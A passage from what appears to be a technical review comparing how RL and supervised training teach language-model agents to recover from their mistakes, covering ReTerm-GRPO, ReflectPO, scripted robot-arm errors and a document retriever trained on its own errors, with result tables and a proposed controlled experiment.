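An earlier method, Agent-R (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), builds corrections by splicing a failed path onto a correct one. This takes less work than having a teacher repair each failure. But if the correct path branched off before the mistake, its actions don't deal with the mistake's effects. In a maze, for example, an agent that has taken a wrong turn must get back to the junction before it can follow the correct route. A repair that starts from a restored snapshot of the failed state has to include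 the steps back.

### Many attempts at the same repair

The recoveries in Xie and colleagues' SFT data all start from failures of the untrained model, but the agent's failures change as it learns. Their RL method, ReTerm-GRPO, so collects new failures during training. At each step, the agent makes 16 attempts at each of eight tasks. If any of the 16 attempts at a task fail, the software adds one of the failures to a queue. The agent then makes 16 attempts to recover from each of two saved failures, starting with the newest. GRPO calculates advantages within each group of 16.

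All 16 recovery attempts start after the same mistakes, so their advantages depend only on what the agent does next. In an ordinary rollout, a mistake and its repair receive the same advantage. Repeated attempts also make a rare repair easier to find. If the agent recovers 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

ReTerm-GRPO reached 34.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 28.0% for ordinary GRPO. The difference is six tasks, which could easily be chance. A language model also judged how often each version recovered from its own errors, which were grouped into five types. The version trained with ReTerm-GRPO did best on all five, but recovered from at most 32% of errors in every category except misused commands.

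In each of five examples, Xie and colleagues resumed the GRPO and ReTerm-GRPO versions from the same failed state. One task was to start a virtual machine that accepts connections on port 2222. The untrained model's first launch had left a process holding that port, so its second launch failed. The GRPO version kept changing the processor and network settings, but the port stayed blocked. The ReTerm-GRPO version found the process using the port, stopped it and launched the machine successfully. These chosen examples illustrate better repairs, but they can't be used to estimate how often either version recovers.

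Some of the improvement is more general. The full training also raised the model's score from 22 to 28 on AIME 2025, a set of 30 maths problems with no environment to repair.

Ouyang and colleagues instead use ordinary GRPO rollouts and treat mistakes and repairs separately within them. Their reward deducts points for each turn and each error, so a successful rollout can still have a negative advantage. In successful rollouts, they set positive advantages to zero on error turns and negative advantages to zero on turns after the last error, so training neither reinforces the mistake nor penalises the repair. Removing this rule lowered the 4B model's success rate from 65.9% to 63.1%, a difference of about five tasks.

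### Hints for repairs the agent rarely tries

Returning an agent to a failed state does not help if it never samples a good repair there. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) use a stronger model to make good repairs more likely.

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and the software finds the points where attempts that began identically diverged and led to different outcomes. It also looks for loops.
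2. At each chosen point, the stronger model compares the worst attempt with a better one and writes a hint about what to check or change. For a loop, it suggests an alternative to the repeated actions.
3. The software restores the failed attempt shortly after the divergence or loop and adds the hint to the latest observation. The agent then finishes the task itself.
4. Training removes the hint from the transcript before updating the agent, so the agent learns to make the repair without it.

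The weight on the agent's new actions is

(reward of the recovery attempt − reward of the original attempt) / σ,

limited to between −1 and 1, where σ measures how much the advantages vary across the batch. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the original attempt failed, a successful recovery gets a positive weight and a failed one gets zero. In that case, the update is close to SFT on the agent's own successful repairs.

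The table shows average success for Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. Reinforce++ is the policy gradient algorithm on which ReflectPO builds.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Reinforce++ | 41.3% |
| Reinforce++ with credit for each branch | 43.2% |
| ReflectPO | 45.4% |

The third row uses ReflectPO's way of assigning credit but no restarts. Restarting with hints therefore accounts for about 2 of the 4 points between ReflectPO and Reinforce++. No version restarted without hints, so the stronger model's hints may matter more than the restart.

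Li and Cai also had a judge model mark every error in the agents' runs and decide whether a later step fixed it. The untrained model fixed 18.7% of its erroneous steps. After Reinforce++ training, the agent succeeded more often and made errors less often, but it recovered from about the same share of them. ReflectPO fixed a further 2.5% of erroneous steps, a small improvement. The trained agents' remaining errors may have been harder to fix.

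### Starting from scripted errors

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, provide the most direct test of whether RL needs to start from error states. They trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to control a simulated robot arm by choosing among four actions: pick, place, return the arm to its home position, and finish.

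A script inserts the errors and saves the resulting states. In these states, an object is in the wrong place, the arm blocks the camera's view, or an object that the task needs is missing. The model first trains with SFT on examples that include recoveries, then with RL that starts from both ordinary and error states.

The RL reward directly credits repairs. A program scores each state as q = progress − penalty, where the penalty covers problems such as misplaced objects. The reward for each pick or place is the change in q. If a misplaced apple lowers q by 0.5, removing it earns 0.5 immediately, even if the robot later fails the task. The rewards for misplacing the apple and then removing it sum to zero, so this part of the reward gives no incentive to make mistakes on purpose.

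The table shows results from 501 held-out error states, in tasks that the model had not seen.

| Training | Corrected the error | Then finished without further errors |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42.5% | 8.6% |
| SFT, then RL without error states | 39.1% | 11.6% |
| SFT, then RL with error states | 65.5% | 22.2% |

RL improved the correction rate only when training included error states. Most of that gain came from blocked views, where the rate rose from 40.7% to 89.2%. The model can fix a blocked view with a single action, moving the arm home, so it may have learned one simple rule. The correction rate for misplaced objects, which take more planning to fix, rose from 27.0% to 40.1%.

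Practice at repairing errors also seems to have improved performance on states without a scripted error. Over all 1,503 test states, a third of which were error states, the share of tasks finished without errors was 10.6% after SFT, 14.2% after RL without error states and 20.9% after RL with them. If the measure for error states counts completion in the same way, the two RL figures imply about 15% and 20% on the states without a scripted error.

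Starting from error states was not enough on its own. When GRPO gave each whole trajectory a single advantage, the model corrected 49.7% of errors but then finished only 5.0% of the tasks cleanly, a lower share than after SFT. The detailed reward depends on a program that can recognise a misplaced object, and few agents outside a simulator have one. The test errors also came from the same three categories as the training errors, so the experiment does not show how the model handles its own mistakes.

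### Whether the mistakes must be the learner's own

Inserted mistakes are easier to collect than real ones. Xie and colleagues argue that inserted mistakes match an agent's own failures poorly, but they did not train the same model on both kinds. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so with a search model in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*.

The model is a document retriever, not a language agent. It looks for the documents needed to answer a question, one at a time. Its input at each step is the question plus everything it has found so far, so a wrong document stays in the input, as a mistake stays in an agent's transcript. The training labels need no extra annotation because the dataset lists the documents each question needs, and the target is always the earliest one still missing. This makes the method a form of DAgger, without RL.

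Qiu and colleagues trained each version of the model on about 4,700 states. Half of the states had only correct documents in their history, and the researchers varied the other half between versions. The synthetic mistakes were plausible wrong documents, with the number per history matched to the model's real mistakes. The table shows how often the model found every required document within its first five results on 1,000 test questions.

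| Other half of the training states | Found everything |
|---|---|
| Correct histories | 44.6% |
| Synthetic mistakes, fixed | 47.9% |
| Synthetic mistakes, resampled each epoch | 47.1% |
| States visited by an earlier version, fixed | 48.4% |
| States visited by an earlier version, resampled each epoch | 47.0% |
| States visited by the current version, collected each epoch | 50.5% |

Training from synthetic mistakes produced about half of the full gain, and training from real mistakes made by an earlier version of the model did little better. The remaining gain came from collecting new failed states as the model changed. Resampling old states did not help, so variety alone does not explain the remaining gain.

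The benefit of new states is less certain than it looks in the table, because each figure there comes from one training run. In five other runs, the version that collected new states averaged 49.3%, about a point above the 48.4% for a fixed set. But new states helped more when the chains of documents were longer than any in training. In one such test, the model trained on new states found everything within ten results for 28.0% of the questions, compared with 22.7% after training on fixed states and 22.3% after training on correct histories.

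Qiu and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They took 3,403 states that the model trained on correct histories had reached, and had each version choose the next document. The table shows how often each version chose a document that was still missing.

| Wrong documents in the history | Correct histories | Earlier version's states | Current version's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
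| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

The three versions perform about equally well when they start from clean states, so general improvement cannot explain the gap between them after a mistake. Supervised training on the learner's own mistakes can therefore teach recovery without RL.

The model mostly learned to disregard wrong documents. Deleting them from the history raised the success rate from 20.8% to 32.1% for the version trained on correct histories, but only from 33.1% to 35.3% for the version trained on current states. Training on real mistakes may matter more for agents that have to undo damage, because the damage and the misunderstanding behind it are harder to imitate than a wrong document.

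A student model can also learn from its mistakes without visiting the states they lead to. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) takes each state in an expert's trajectory, samples the student's likely wrong action there, and trains the student to prefer the expert's action, without ever carrying out the wrong one. On simulated customer-service tasks, this raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 21.7% after SFT to 41.4%, about the same as GRPO's 40.0%. Some training transcripts included an inserted error and its correction, but the student was not trained to make that correction. Most of the gain probably came from avoiding mistakes, so whole-task success can rise substantially even when the student doesn't practice repairing its own errors.

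### What would separate the three choices

The studies differ in all three choices, and each one's closest comparison isolates something different.

| Study | Whose mistake | Who repairs it | Update | What the closest comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, first stage | student | teacher | SFT | further training of any kind |
| Xie and colleagues, second stage | current agent | agent | RL | practice from failed states |
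| Ouyang and colleagues | teacher | teacher | SFT | masking the mistake |
| Li and Cai | current agent | agent, with a hint | RL | restarts and hints together |
| Wang and colleagues | script | agent | RL | error states in RL |
| Qiu and colleagues | current model | known answers | supervised | the source and age of the mistakes |

None of these comparisons holds the states and repairs fixed while switching between SFT and RL. The mathematics suggests this switch could matter less than the other choices. Suppose an agent samples repairs from a saved state, and each earns a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Only successful repairs then contribute to the policy gradient, each with a weight of 1, as in SFT. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update. A first SFT update on all the agent's newly sampled successful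 repairs therefore moves it in the same average direction as RL.

SFT and RL diverge when the repairs don't come from the current agent. Old repairs start from mistakes that the agent may no longer make. A teacher's repairs can include actions that the agent would almost never sample, which gives SFT an advantage over RL when all of the agent's own attempts fail. GRPO also gives more weight to states where success is rare, as long as at least one attempt succeeds.

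A controlled experiment would train five copies of the same model, each with the same tasks, number of environment steps and number of training tokens. The agent would make 16 recovery attempts from each saved failure. One copy would train with SFT on the successful attempts, and another with GRPO on all 16. Two more would train in the same two ways on attempts from clean starts, to show what the failed states add. The fifth would train with SFT on a teacher's successful repairs of the same failures.

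The experimenter would then repeat the comparison with inserted mistakes that are as harmful and as easy to notice as the agent's own. In each case, they would run one version with the original set of failures and another with new ones collected as the agent improved.

All the trained agents would continue from the same held-out failures, without being told that anything had gone wrong, and from matching states without a mistake. If the SFT and GRPO copies recovered equally often, and both did better than the copies trained from clean starts, practice from failed states would matter more than choosing RL over SFT. If only the GRPO copy improved, the likely reason would be that GRPO also learns from failed repairs, which SFT discards.
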